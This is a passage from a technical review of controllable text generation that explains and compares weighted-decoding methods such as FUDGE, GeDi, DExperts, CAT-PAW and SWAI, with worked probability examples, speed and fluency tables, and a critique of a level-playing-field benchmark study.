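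The best evidence for gradient search comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. On Qwen, the combined score for truthful and informative answers was 0.741 with gradient search, 0.708 with the best fixed vector and 0.675 without steering. Gradient search also changed the next-token probabilities much less than the fixed vectors did. Because this test used ordinary queries, it supports adjusting the size of the edit to each text but doesn't show whether sparse features are useful.

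## Reweighting the next-token distribution: FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts

PPLM edits GPT-2's cache to change its next-token probabilities. Several methods from 2020 and 2021 change those probabilities directly and leave the weights and activations alone. This avoids the gradient steps that make PPLM slow, and it also works on models whose activations are inaccessible. For example, OpenAI offered GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, through an online interface that returned log-probabilities for at most the 100 most likely next tokens. *GeDi* points out that PPLM can't run on such an interface because it needs hidden states and gradients. A reweighting method can adjust the returned probabilities, pick a token, and send the lengthened text back for the next step.

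The literature calls this approach weighted decoding. Its general form is:

$$p_{\text{new}}(w)\;\propto\;p(w)\,s(w)^{\lambda}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the base model's probability for token $w$, $s(w)$ is a score for how well the token fits the attribute, and $\lambda$ is the control strength. The methods differ mainly in where the score comes from.

### Raising listed words directly

The simplest reweighting adds a constant to the logit of every word on a list. Since softmax exponentiates the logits, adding 4 multiplies a word's odds against any unlisted word by $e^4$, or about 55. Yang and Klein (2021) tried this in *FUDGE* on GPT-2 medium with a list of fantasy words, generating 60 passages at each setting.

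| Added to the logits | Distinct listed words per passage | Perplexity | Dist-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 34.5 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 34.7 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 14.5 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 2.35 | 7.5 | 0.01 |

The bonus has almost no effect at 1, and at 8 the text collapses into repetition. Perplexity improves as the text gets worse, as it usually does when text is repetitive. Yang and Klein chose 4, the only value that gave reasonable control without a collapse, but the text still became repetitive when they moved to PPLM's seven topics. The average perplexity of those passages was 33.8 under GPT, lower than for plain GPT-2, but about 7,800 under Transformer-XL, a different language model. A few extreme passages probably account for most of the Transformer-XL average, but no other method produced such a large gap between the two models' scores.

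A constant bonus does not depend on context. "Planet" gets the same boost after "The pizza came with extra" as after "The telescope found a new", and the boost continues even when the passage is well on topic. The method also cannot control attributes that no single word carries, such as a rhyme at the end of the line.

### FUDGE: a forecast of the finished text

FUDGE, short for Future Discriminators for Generation, replaces the constant with a forecast. A classifier takes the text so far plus one candidate token, and estimates the probability that the *finished* text will have the attribute. Bayes' rule then gives:

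$$P(x_i\mid x_{<i},a)\;\propto\;P(x_i\mid x_{<i})\,P(a\mid x_{1:i})$$

Suppose a user wants a positive passage, and after "The service was" the base model gives "awful" a probability of 0.6 and "fine" 0.4. If the classifier estimates that the passage will be positive with probability 0.1 after "awful" and 0.7 after "fine", multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.06 and 0.28. Rescaling these products to sum to 1 gives "fine" a probability of 0.82.

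To train the classifier, Yang and Klein cut each labelled text into all its prefixes and give every prefix the label of the full text. If a favourable review begins "The service was slow but", that prefix counts as a positive example, even though it contains only a complaint.

This gives FUDGE some of the foresight that PPLM lacks. In one test it had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables "clear" would already have made sense, but FUDGE produced "pretty" first, so that "clear" was the tenth syllable. PPLM never completed a couplet correctly. Its classifiers work from GPT-2's last layer and predicted metre and rhyme very poorly, whereas FUDGE's classifiers work from the text itself.

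For topics, the classifier estimates the probability that a given word will appear later in the passage. Demanding every word on a list would be too much, so FUDGE asks for about $\lambda$ of the $N$ words, by adding this to each candidate's logit:

$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P(w_j\mid x_{1:i})$$

With $\lambda=4$ and PPLM's 18-word Space list, each word's log-probability gets a weight of about 0.22. One of the Space passages mentions "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". "Ship" isn't on the list, but "Earth" is, and mentioning a ship can lead naturally to mentioning Earth.

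Bayes' formula is exact, so FUDGE's errors come from the classifier and from one shortcut: to save time, it scores only the base model's 200 most likely tokens. Changing that number to 100 or 400 made little difference to topic control. The classifier matters more, and a perfect one would predict how GPT-2 itself will continue the text. For couplets and topics, Yang and Klein trained on 10 million passages sampled from GPT-2 medium, which suits this purpose and requires no human labels. A classifier trained on human film reviews would instead predict how reviewers continue a text, which may differ from how GPT-2 does.

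FUDGE combines attributes as PPLM does, by adding log-probabilities. The couplets used three classifiers, for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence. Multiplying the classifier's output by a constant can strengthen the control, but Yang and Klein avoid this because the result no longer follows Bayes' rule.

### GeDi: one small model, two control codes

A classifier as large as GPT-2 would have to run once for every candidate token, up to 50,257 times per step. FUDGE reduces this computation by using a small classifier and scoring only a short list of candidates. GeDi (generative discriminator) scores the entire vocabulary with two runs of a language model.

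That model is a GPT-2 medium fine-tuned with control codes, one for the wanted class $c$ (say, positive reviews) and one for the unwanted class $\bar c$. At each step it runs once with each code. Each run gives a probability for every token, and Bayes' rule turns the two sets into class probabilities, much as Keskar and colleagues did for source attribution. For the first token, with equal priors:

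$$P(c\mid w)=\frac{P(w\mid c)}{P(w\mid c)+P(w\mid\bar c)},\qquad p_{\text{new}}(w)\;\propto\;p(w)\,P(c\mid w)^{\omega}$$

If the wanted code in the example gives "awful" a probability of 0.2 and "fine" 0.8, and the unwanted code gives the reverse, the class probabilities are also 0.2 and 0.8. With the exponent $\omega$ at 1, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, and normalizing them raises "fine" from 0.4 to 0.73.

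Comparing two codes cancels whatever they have in common. A model trained on film reviews may make "cinematic" likely under both codes, but if the word's probability is the same under each, its class probability is 0.5, as for any neutral word. This addresses the main weakness of control codes, which is that they also reproduce other features of their training text. *GeDi* tested this on the openings of book chapters. Annotators thought 61% of the continuations resembled film reviews when the fine-tuned model generated them directly, but fewer than 5% when the same model only guided GPT-2 XL.

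The topic version uses the codes "true" and "false", each followed by a topic name. Half of the training texts have the code "false" and the wrong topic name. A user can then enter a topic that never appeared in this training. A model trained on science, sports and business produced passages about space, fires and history, presumably because GPT-2 had already learned what those words mean.

GeDi also filters the tokens. It ranks them by class probability, keeps the top ones until they cover 20–30% of the reweighted probability, and discards the rest. In a test on sentiment, filtering without reweighting did almost as well as the full method, but for toxicity the reweighting contributed more.

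The same tests also tried a small LSTM classifier, a type of recurrent network, in place of the fine-tuned GPT-2. A separate sentiment classifier found the right sentiment in 73% of the passages generated with the LSTM, compared with 96% for GeDi, and generation was slightly slower with the LSTM. This seems to conflict with FUDGE's results, since its classifiers are also small LSTMs. Training data may explain part of the difference. FUDGE's topic and couplet classifiers learned from millions of generated passages and were trained to forecast from prefixes, whereas *GeDi* doesn't describe training its LSTM on prefixes.

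### DExperts: a difference of logits

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, leave out the classification step. They fine-tune one GPT-2 on text with the wanted attribute (the expert) and another on text with the unwanted one (the anti-expert). If $\mathbf z$, $\mathbf z^+$ and $\mathbf z^-$ are the logits of the base model, expert and anti-expert, the new probabilities are:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathbf z+\alpha(\mathbf z^+-\mathbf z^-)\big),\qquad\text{or}\qquad p_{\text{new}}(w)\;\propto\;p(w)\left(\frac{p^+(w)}{p^-(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

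With the same probabilities as before, the ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for "awful" and 4 for "fine". At $\alpha=1$ the products are 0.15 and 1.6, so "fine" has a probability of 0.91 after normalizing.

The ratio can capture patterns that a word list would miss. Liu and colleagues give the example "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The anti-expert, a model trained on toxic comments, gives more weight to "her" than to "his" as the next word. Neither word is offensive, but subtracting the anti-expert's logits makes the violent continuation less likely.

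Ratios are unreliable for very rare tokens, as PREADD's trouble with nonsensical words showed. DExperts therefore keeps only the base model's most likely tokens, up to 90% of the total probability in these experiments, before adding the difference. All other tokens stay excluded, however high their ratios.

Liu and colleagues also tried using the base model as its own expert, which leaves only the anti-expert to train. The logits become $(1+\alpha)\mathbf z-\alpha\mathbf z^-$, which is PREADD's formula with a negative strength and a fine-tuned model in place of the prompt. This version still reduced toxicity well, but its text was less fluent than with a trained expert. It also mostly failed to continue negative openings positively, which suggests that steering away from negative text isn't enough to produce positive text.

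For sentiment, just under 5,000 film reviews per model were enough, and fine-tuning even GPT-2 Large took about three minutes on one graphics card. The toxicity models used 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million harmless ones, and fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on the harmless set took over 14 hours. Most of that data and training may be unnecessary, since DExperts reduced toxicity roughly as much as GeDi with only about 650 comments and three minutes of training.

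### Where GeDi and DExperts agree and where they part

In the example, GeDi at exponent 2 gives products of 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 and 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.256, so "fine" gets 0.91, exactly as with DExperts at $\alpha=1$. To see why, let $r$ be the ratio of a word's wanted-class probability to its unwanted-class probability. DExperts multiplies the base probability by $r^\alpha$, and GeDi by:

$$\left(\frac{r}{1+r}\right)^{\omega}$$

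"Fine" is four times as likely as "awful" in the wanted class and a quarter as likely in the unwanted class. DExperts combines both ratios, multiplying the odds of "fine" by 4 × 4 = 16. In GeDi's formula, each word's probabilities in the two classes add up to 1, so the denominators cancel and only the first factor of 4 remains, which gives 16 when squared.

The match depends on this symmetry. If two words have ratios of 4 and 100, DExperts at $\alpha=1$ favours the second by a factor of 25, but GeDi's scores are 0.80 and 0.99, which are nearly equal. For ratios of 1/4 and 1/100, GeDi's scores are 0.20 and 0.01, which differ by a factor of about 20. GeDi therefore penalises clearly unwanted words but hardly distinguishes good words from very good ones.

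The two methods also differ on longer text because DExperts uses only the next token's ratio, given the text so far, while GeDi classifies the whole passage by multiplying the ratios of all its tokens. Suppose each of the first 20 tokens was 1.5 times as likely in the wanted class. Their combined ratio is about 3,300, and GeDi's class probability is 0.9988 if the next word is "awful" and 0.9999 if it is "fine". The passage is already so clearly positive that the next word barely changes this probability, so the reweighting has almost no effect.

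*GeDi* found the same problem in practice and corrected it by taking the $t$-th root of each passage probability, where $t$ is the length:

$$P(c\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{P(x_{1:t}\mid c)^{1/t}}{P(x_{1:t}\mid c)^{1/t}+P(x_{1:t}\mid\bar c)^{1/t}}$$

The two class probabilities are now 0.58 and 0.61. The difference is still small, so GeDi uses large exponents: 30 for sentiment, 90 for reducing GPT-3's toxicity and 150 for topics. Raising the two probabilities to the power of 30 makes the second about 5 times the first.

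A fixed exponent also has less effect as the passage grows. If the earlier text is neutral, an exponent of 30 multiplies the odds of "fine" over "awful" by $4^{30/t}$, which is 8 at the 20th token but only 1.5 at the 100th. DExperts multiplies them by 16 at either position, as long as its two models each give the same probabilities at both. GeDi's filter doesn't weaken in this way because it depends on the ranking of the tokens, and this may be why it contributes so much.

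Liu and colleagues conclude that combining the models' predictions directly steers better than computing class probabilities from them. They retrained GeDi's sentiment model on their own data, and it did slightly worse than the original, so training data probably doesn't explain DExperts' advantage. But GeDi ran with its filter and a repetition penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the predictions are combined.

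### What the extra models cost

GeDi and DExperts both add two forward passes per token. GeDi keeps one extra model in memory and runs it twice, while DExperts keeps two and runs each once. Liu and colleagues timed both methods on the same graphics card, with GPT-2 Large as the base model.

| Method | Extra models | Seconds per 20-token continuation | Compared with GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | None | 0.094 | 1 |
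| DExperts, small | Two of 124M | 0.186 | 2.0 |
| DExperts, medium | Two of 355M | 0.240 | 2.6 |
| GeDi | One of 355M | 0.276 | 2.9 |
| DExperts, large | Two of 774M | 0.334 | 3.6 |
| PPLM | A small classifier | 25.39 | 270 |

The guiding models can stay small as the base model grows, so they add proportionally less computation. In *GeDi*'s tests on GPT-2 XL, generation took 0.095 seconds per token instead of 0.060, an increase of 58%. On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the extra computation would be negligible. Small guides also seem to lose little effectiveness, since DExperts reduced toxicity as well with its smallest experts as with its largest.

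PPLM's slowdown varies widely between tests. It took 52 times as long as plain GPT-2 XL in *GeDi*'s measurements and 270 times as long as GPT-2 Large in the table. Both figures are well below the factor Madotto and colleagues found on DialoGPT. These tests didn't include FUDGE, but Yang and Klein report that it generated 420 passages of 80 tokens in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours on the same hardware.

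All of these methods require a shared vocabulary because they multiply probabilities token by token, so "delicious" has to be the same token in every model. The sizes of GPT-2 share one vocabulary, which GPT-3 also used, so GPT-2 experts could steer GPT-3. CTRL has a different vocabulary and couldn't guide GPT-2 without some way of translating between the two. Within one family, though, a developer can swap the base model for a larger one without retraining anything. PPLM's classifiers, by contrast, depend on the base model's activations, so Liu and colleagues had to retrain them when they moved from GPT-2 Medium to Large.

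GPT-3's interface gave only the top 100 token probabilities at each step, so a method couldn't raise the probability of any token ranked lower. *GeDi* gives this limit as the reason for tripling its exponent with GPT-3.

### Control strength against fluency

All of these methods trade some fluency for stronger control. Yang and Klein varied the number of list words that FUDGE targets. Raising it from 2 to 4 increased their topic measure from 0.49 to 0.59 and barely changed perplexity (38.6 to 40.7). Raising it from 4 to 8 increased the measure to 0.76, but perplexity rose to 56.5. Liu and colleagues found that the trade-off in DExperts followed a smooth curve as they varied $\alpha$ between −3.4 and 3.4. They chose 3.2 for sentiment because, beyond that point, further losses of fluency brought smaller and smaller gains in sentiment control.

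In *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) compared PPLM, FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts on GPT-2 medium at many control strengths. They used each method to continue "My dog died" and "The food is awful" positively, plotted perplexity against a classifier's probability of positive sentiment, and fitted a straight line to each method's curve. A slope of 100 means that perplexity rises by 10 points for every 10-percentage-point rise in this probability. They repeated the test with 15 neutral openings such as "The lake".

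| Method | Slope, negative openings | With a regulator | Slope, neutral openings | With a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 137 | 57 | 127 | 57 |
| GeDi | 82 | 36 | 94 | 53 |
| FUDGE | 72 | 18 | 54 | 37 |
| DExperts | 65 | 30 | 68 | 45 |

PPLM has the steepest trade-off for extra control in both tests. The order of the others is less certain, because DExperts has the flattest curve on negative openings and FUDGE has the flattest on neutral ones. Sampling also differed in the first test, where PPLM drew from the 10 most likely tokens, GeDi and DExperts from the top 100, and FUDGE from the top 200. In the second test, all four drew from the top 10.

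### Steering only where the attribute fits

Gu and colleagues attribute the loss of fluency to applying the same control strength at every position. In one example, PPLM continued "The potato" on a military topic by calling the potato "one of the world's first war weapons", and the passage soon ended in repetitions of "war". After "world's first", unmodified GPT-2 gave its highest probabilities to words like "vegetables" and "crops", so PPLM was forcing in a military word where hardly any fitted.

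Their remedy, CAT-PAW, adds a regulator $f$ that changes the control strength from token to token:

$$p_{\text{new}}(w)\;\propto\;p(w)\,s(w)^{\lambda f},\qquad f=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{v\in W}p(v)$$

$W$ is a list of words related to the attribute, and $\tau$ is a threshold. If $\tau$ is 0.01 and the base model gives the listed words a total probability of 0.002, then $f=0.2$ and the method applies control at a fifth of its usual strength. If the total is 0.03, then $f=3$ and the control is three times its usual strength. In the text generated with the regulator, the potato became one of the world's first major crops, and the British navy appears in the next sentence as a consumer of potatoes.

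For sentiment, the list contains both positive and negative words, because either kind indicates a place where an opinion belongs. After "The fruit tastes", for example, GPT-2 may well give "awful" a high probability, which is when to raise the probability of "delicious".

The regulator lowered every slope in the table, but on neutral openings FUDGE's slope fell by only about a third instead of three quarters. The figure for PPLM is 56.84 in both tests, so one of the two is probably a copying error. Human judges compared each method at its best setting, with and without the regulator. In all four cases, they rated the text produced with the regulator as more positive and equally or slightly more fluent.

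The regulator works only for attributes that a word list can capture, which Gu and colleagues concede rules out styles such as clickbait. Ambiguous words on the list, such as "company" for the military topic, cause problems for it, as they do for PPLM. The threshold also needs tuning for each method. For positive sentiment, it was 0.05 with PPLM and 0.0005 with GeDi. A second regulator, a small network trained to predict where sentiment words occur, needs no list when it runs. It usually did worse than the word list, perhaps because its training labels were generated automatically and contained many errors.

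### Word counts instead of extra models

Some recent work returns to adding a constant to selected logits, but selects the words more carefully. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, propose SWAI, which needs no auxiliary model, only labelled texts to count words in. SWAI measures how much more common each token is in texts of the wanted class than in the others, as a difference of log-odds. It then divides this difference by its standard error so that rare words don't get extreme scores by chance.

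During generation, SWAI takes the base model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. This multiplies their odds against the other 50 by about 4.5. The simple method that Yang and Klein tested multiplied the odds of a few listed words by 55 or more, regardless of context. Because SWAI gives the same modest boost to half of the 100 tokens, no single word can dominate the output.

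The experiments used base models from Meta's Llama family, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o as the judge. These results are for the larger model. Reading level and politeness each had three levels, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Method | Right reading level | Right politeness | Perplexity, politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 37% | 57% | 18.6 |
| GeDi | 39% | 22% | 52.0 |
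| DExperts | 35% | 69% | 15.6 |
| SWAI | 85% | 77% | 25.9 |

SWAI is the most accurate method, but its margin on reading level probably overstates its advantage. GeDi and DExperts are both close to chance on that task, and GeDi is below chance on politeness, which suggests that these versions weren't working properly. An and colleagues also tried four sizes of bonus on the reading-level data and reported the best one. Accuracy was 65% with a bonus of 1.0, peaked at 1.5, and fell at 2.0 and 2.5, so this method too has a limited range of useful strengths. On politeness, where DExperts clearly worked, it was 8 points less accurate than SWAI but had much lower perplexity. In a test on toxic text, SWAI was slightly more accurate, while DExperts had the better F1 score (0.585 against 0.552).

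The evidence that the word scores themselves matter is stronger. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens and kept everything else the same, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points. When they asked for elementary texts but used the scores for advanced ones, accuracy dropped from 92% to 10%. Three human annotators recognised the intended reading level in 63% to 78% of SWAI's texts, depending on the level. Word counts seem to be enough for reading level, which shows in the choice of individual words, but they can't represent an attribute that depends on how words combine, such as rhyme or a sarcastic tone.

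## Comparisons on topic, sentiment and exact wording

Dathathri and colleagues, who introduced PPLM, also compared it with three other methods: CTRL, the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues had tuned on human preferences, and a simple form of weighted decoding. Judges saw a PPLM passage next to one from another method, without being told which was which, and marked the passage that better showed the attribute, or both, or neither. A method's score therefore depends on the method it was paired with. PPLM's sentiment score ranges from 61.1% to 84.4% across the pairings, so only scores within a row are comparable.

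| Attribute | Rival | Rival's passages | Rival's score | PPLM's score | Fluency, rival | Fluency, PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | CTRL | 100 | 50.0% | 56.0% | 3.63 | 3.61 |
| Topic | Weighted decoding | 420 | 35.7% | 47.8% | 3.48 | 3.87 |
| Sentiment | CTRL | 30 | 76.7% | 70.0% | 3.54 | 3.36 |
| Sentiment | Weighted decoding | 90 | 18.9% | 61.1% | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Positive sentiment only | Tuned GPT-2 | 45 | 13.3% | 84.4% | 3.31 | 3.68 |

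The differences between PPLM and CTRL could easily be due to chance. They differ by 6 passages in 100 on topic and by 2 passages on sentiment (23 correct against 21). CTRL's topic score also depends on how well its codes matched the topics. For Religion, Dathathri and colleagues used the code Christianity, and all 20 passages were on topic. Only 25% were on topic for Legal, and 35% for Computers. Military and Space had no matching code, so this comparison left them out.

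PPLM also benefited from reranking, while CTRL produced only one passage per opening. Without reranking, PPLM's sentiment score in the earlier test was 39.6%, about half of CTRL's.

The tuned GPT-2's score of 13.3% is surprisingly low. An automatic classifier labelled 77.8% of the same passages positive, and Ziegler and colleagues' judges had preferred the model's text to plain GPT-2's in 88% of cases. But the classifier had no "neither" option, so it could label a neutral passage positive because of a few pleasant words. The human judges may have passed over a mildly positive passage because the PPLM passage beside it was more enthusiastic. The tuned model had also learned from short continuations of novels, which are very different from text that opens with "The potato". Its perplexity of 217, compared with 42 for plain GPT-2, suggests that something was wrong with the text. A more detailed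 table in the same paper gives 26.7% instead of 13.3%, without explanation, but PPLM's score is much higher than both figures.

### Activations or output probabilities?

Dathathri and colleagues concluded from these results that changing a model's activations works better than reweighting its output. But their weighted decoding was a weak baseline. For topics, it multiplied the probability of every listed word by 11 and then sampled from the five most likely tokens, which did not directly raise the probability of related words missing from the list. Its results varied widely by topic, with 63.3% of passages on topic for Legal and 10% for Space.

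For sentiment, the baseline used PPLM's classifier, multiplying each candidate token's probability by the classifier's score for the text with that token added. This had no visible effect. Judges found the right sentiment in 18.9% of passages, compared with 19.3% for plain GPT-2 in the earlier test, and both scored 52.2% on the automatic classifier.

The likely reason is that PPLM's classifier averages over all tokens, so one new word hardly changes the score of a 20-token passage. If the classifier gives 0.52 with "delicious" and 0.50 with "raw", multiplying by these scores changes the odds between the two words by only 4%. PPLM's ten updates per token, by contrast, have a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the experiment compared a strong change to the activations with a very weak change to the probabilities. Raising the classifier's score to a high power, as GeDi does, would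 have similarly strengthened the baseline.

FUDGE is a much better test of the idea because it also changes only the output probabilities, but bases those changes on a prediction about the finished text. Yang and Klein compared it with four other methods on PPLM's seven topics, using 420 passages per method and three crowdworkers for each pair.

| Rival | Rival on topic | FUDGE on topic | Fluency, rival | Fluency, FUDGE |
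|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 16% | 78% | 4.11 | 4.30 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 24% | 76% | 3.95 | 4.22 |
| Bonus for listed words | 49% | 75% | 2.50 | 4.21 |
| PPLM without reranking | 45% | 74% | 4.05 | 4.16 |

FUDGE beat PPLM by 29 points, and its text was slightly more fluent. Reranking would probably not have closed the gap, since it added only about five points to PPLM's topic score in the original PPLM paper. So although PPLM had beaten weighted decoding, editing activations is not better in general. The result doesn't prove that reweighting is better either, because FUDGE's classifier had learned from ten million generated passages, while PPLM had only a list of words.

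The bonus for listed words did about as well as PPLM on topic, but it made the text much less fluent. As a second measure, Yang and Klein found a closely related word for each listed word that was not itself on the list, and counted how many different related words appeared in each passage. FUDGE averaged 0.59, PPLM 0.48 and plain GPT-2 0.22. The bonus for listed words averaged only 0.14, less than plain GPT-2, because it made GPT-2 repeat the listed words instead of writing about the topic.

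The fine-tuned GPT-2 worked like a model with control codes, because each training passage began with a word that appeared later in the passage. This model also tended to repeat the listed words. Yang and Klein suspect that the repetition came from the training passages, since GPT-2 had written them and its text is more repetitive than human writing.

### Twelve systems on the same openings

Researchers usually test a new method with their own choice of openings and classifier, which makes it hard to compare results across papers. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2025) reran 12 published systems under shared conditions. The study found 44 papers with suitable methods for controlling sentiment, topic or keywords, but only 10 came with both code and trained models. It dropped two of these and added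 PPLM, CTRL and two prompted chat models.

The 7,231 openings came from four datasets. Each system wrote a text for every opening and every requested attribute, with three different random seeds. Three classifiers judged each text, and control effectiveness is the average of their results. No people judged the texts. These are the results for the systems that controlled sentiment or topic on its own, with the prompted models given an instruction but no examples:

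| System | Model that writes the text | Right sentiment | Right topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | GPT-2 medium | 92.6% | 84.3% |
| DisCup | GPT-2 Large | 91.5% | – |
| GeDi | GPT-2 XL | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Prompt | Llama 2, 70B | 90.7% | 55.6% |
| Prompt | Falcon, 40B | 79.8% | 45.9% |
| PPLM | GPT-2 medium | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| BOLT | GPT-2 Large | 63.6% | – |
| CAT-PAW | GPT-2 medium | 61.1% | 62.0% |
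| DExperts | GPT-2 Large | 50.4% | – |
| CTRL | CTRL | – | 40.6% |
| Guessing | – | 50% | 25% |

Prior CTG and DisCup, like the soft prompts described earlier, put trained vectors in front of the text. BOLT adds a bias to the logits at every position and adjusts these biases by gradient descent for each new text.

Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised methods consistently outperform general-purpose models, but their sentiment results don't really support this. Llama 2, prompted with an instruction, came within two points of the best system and beat four of the seven specialised ones. Both prompted models date from 2023, so the comparison understates what a current chat assistant could do.

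The gap on topic is much larger, but the wording of the prompts may explain part of it. The four topics were World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology, the categories of a news collection called AG News. Llama 2 was prompted for a text "with a [category] topic", whereas Prior CTG and GeDi had these categories built in. "A World topic" is an odd way to ask for international news, and World was one of the two lowest-scoring categories.

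Adding two examples to the prompt made the results worse. On sentiment, Llama 2 fell from 90.7% to 82.1% and Falcon from 79.8% to 65.8%. This seems to contradict Ajwani and colleagues, who found that examples helped GPT-2 Large, but Lorandi and Belz used bad examples for most of the openings because they reused the same two sentences for every kind of control. Their example of positive sentiment was a sentence about the cooling of the Moon's interior, and their example of negative sentiment was one about the size of a company's sail. Both are neutral, so they would mislead a model that learned from them.

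### How much the classifiers disagree

The ranking of the systems can depend on the classifier. Two of the three sentiment classifiers scored GeDi at 95.0% and 97.6%, ahead of Prior CTG, but the third scored it at 81.0%, more than 11 points behind Prior CTG.

That third classifier seems to be biased towards negative labels. When Lorandi and Belz tested it on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, it missed 27% of the positive ones but was nearly always right when it called a review positive. This fits GeDi's results, which were almost perfect for negative requests and weaker for positive ones. The classifier also comes from the work that introduced Prior CTG, which may give Prior CTG an advantage, although the corresponding topic classifier gave it none.

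GeDi ranks third on sentiment when the three classifiers' scores are averaged, but first, with 97.4%, when their majority vote is used. PPLM's topic score ranges from 65.9% to 81.9% depending on the classifier. A ten-point difference between two papers that used different classifiers may therefore be due entirely to the classifiers.

### Checking the low and high scores

A test is unfair if one of the systems isn't working, even when they all share the same openings and classifiers. DExperts scored 50.4% on sentiment, about the same as guessing, compared with 95.4% on the neutral openings in its original paper. The settings that Lorandi and Belz list for DExperts include $\alpha=0$, which removes the influence of the expert and anti-expert and leaves plain GPT-2 Large.

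A model without steering should score almost exactly 50%, because it writes the same kind of text whatever the request. If 60% of its texts are positive, it is right for 60% of the positive requests and 40% of the negative ones. DExperts scored between 50.3% and 50.5% on all three classifiers, which is hard to explain if the steering was on. Liu and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 3.2 for sentiment, and even their version without an expert used 2.0 in either direction. The new result almost certainly measures GPT-2 Large without steering, so it is not evidence against DExperts.

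Another system, Multi CTG, may have had a similar problem. Lorandi and Belz used it only for requests that combined a sentiment with one of the four topics. It got the sentiment right in 50.1% of cases, the topic in 24.9% and both in 12.5%, which is about what random guessing would give.

PPLM's topic score has the opposite problem, because it probably covers only the easiest topic. PPLM has no word lists for sports, business or world news. Lorandi and Belz matched nothing to those three categories, and matched PPLM's Science, Computers and Space lists to Science/Technology, where systems generally scored highest. PPLM's 72.1% is therefore not comparable with GeDi's 84.0%, which averages all four categories. The same applies to CAT-PAW's score.

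The input may also have helped PPLM. Lorandi and Belz put the name of the requested attribute and a colon before each opening, so PPLM ran with a short prompt as well as its cache updates. But it generated only one passage at a time, so there was no reranking. These two changes work in opposite directions, and their effects can't be separated in this test.

CTRL scored poorly on topic partly because its fixed list of codes fits the news categories badly. It had no code for world news, and its codes for business were Finance and Legal. Its code for sports was Fitness, which stands for a forum about exercise. A text about bench presses follows that code, but a classifier trained on news articles may not recognise it as sport. The poor fit is a limitation of CTRL, but it makes the topic score weak evidence of how reliably CTRL follows the codes it has.

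### SLOR and perplexity

Lorandi and Belz measured fluency with SLOR, short for syntactic log-odds ratio, as well as with perplexity. SLOR compares the probability that a scoring model gives a text with how common the text's words are in general:

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\big(\ln p_M(S)-\ln p_u(S)\big)$$

Here $|S|$ is the length of the text, $p_M(S)$ is its probability under the scoring model, and $p_u(S)$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities without context. Higher scores are better.

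Suppose the scoring model gives "a" a probability of 0.02 after "The chicken was", the same as its overall frequency. It gives "marinated" a probability of 0.005, compared with an overall frequency of 0.000001. "A" results in better perplexity because it is the more probable word here. But "a" gets a SLOR score of 0 and "marinated" gets 8.5, because the context makes "marinated" 5,000 times as likely as usual. SLOR therefore doesn't penalise a text just for using rare words.

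For the GPT-2 methods, perplexity and SLOR are almost perfectly correlated on sentiment, at −0.98 (negative because low perplexity is good and high SLOR is good). Including the two prompted models, Llama 2 and Falcon, weakens the correlation to −0.07. With the plain instruction, Falcon's average perplexity was 1,911, compared with 30 for PPLM, but its SLOR was only slightly lower (12.7 against 12.9).

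Lorandi and Belz attribute this to perplexity's bias against fluent text with uncommon words, but averaging may matter just as much. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 30 and one has 200,000, the average is about 2,030. SLOR uses logarithms, so a single bad text has much less influence on its average. Falcon may have written mostly normal text and a few very strange outputs, which would raise its average perplexity far above that of its typical text.

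Perplexity's other weakness is that it rewards repetition. SLOR doesn't fix this and may make it worse. Once "marinated" has appeared several times in a row, the scoring model might give the next occurrence a probability of 0.9, which is worth 13.7 points because the word is rare in general. On topic, CTRL had the best SLOR of any system (15.0) and the best perplexity (17.9). But its Dist-2 was 4.2%, so only about one word pair in 24 was new. The next lowest Dist-2 on that task was 31.5%.

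Lorandi and Belz attribute the repetition to CTRL's reliance on its codes, but their settings suggest a simpler cause. They allowed CTRL up to 256 tokens, while the other systems had limits between 20 and 100, and longer texts repeat more words. They also don't list the repetition penalty that Keskar and colleagues recommend for CTRL. In PPLM's comparison, where CTRL ran with its own code, its Dist-2 on topic was 0.84, though on far fewer passages. The fluency and diversity rankings in Lorandi and Belz's test are both unreliable for CTRL.

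### Old results, speed and combined requests

Six of the systems had published results on one of the four datasets, which gave eight scores to compare. Five of the scores were lower in the new test. BOLT's sentiment score fell from 80.1% to 64.9%, and Prior CTG's from 99.7% to 91.6%. PPLM's score rose slightly, from 78.8% to 82.2%, and CAT-PAW's topic score rose from 49.1% to 76.5%, although the new figure seems to cover only science.

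The correlation between the old and new scores is 0.31, which Lorandi and Belz take as a sign that published claims can be seriously misleading. However, most of the disagreement comes from one DExperts score, and without it the correlation is 0.74. Seven scores are too few to prove much, but published results seem to be a rough guide to performance.

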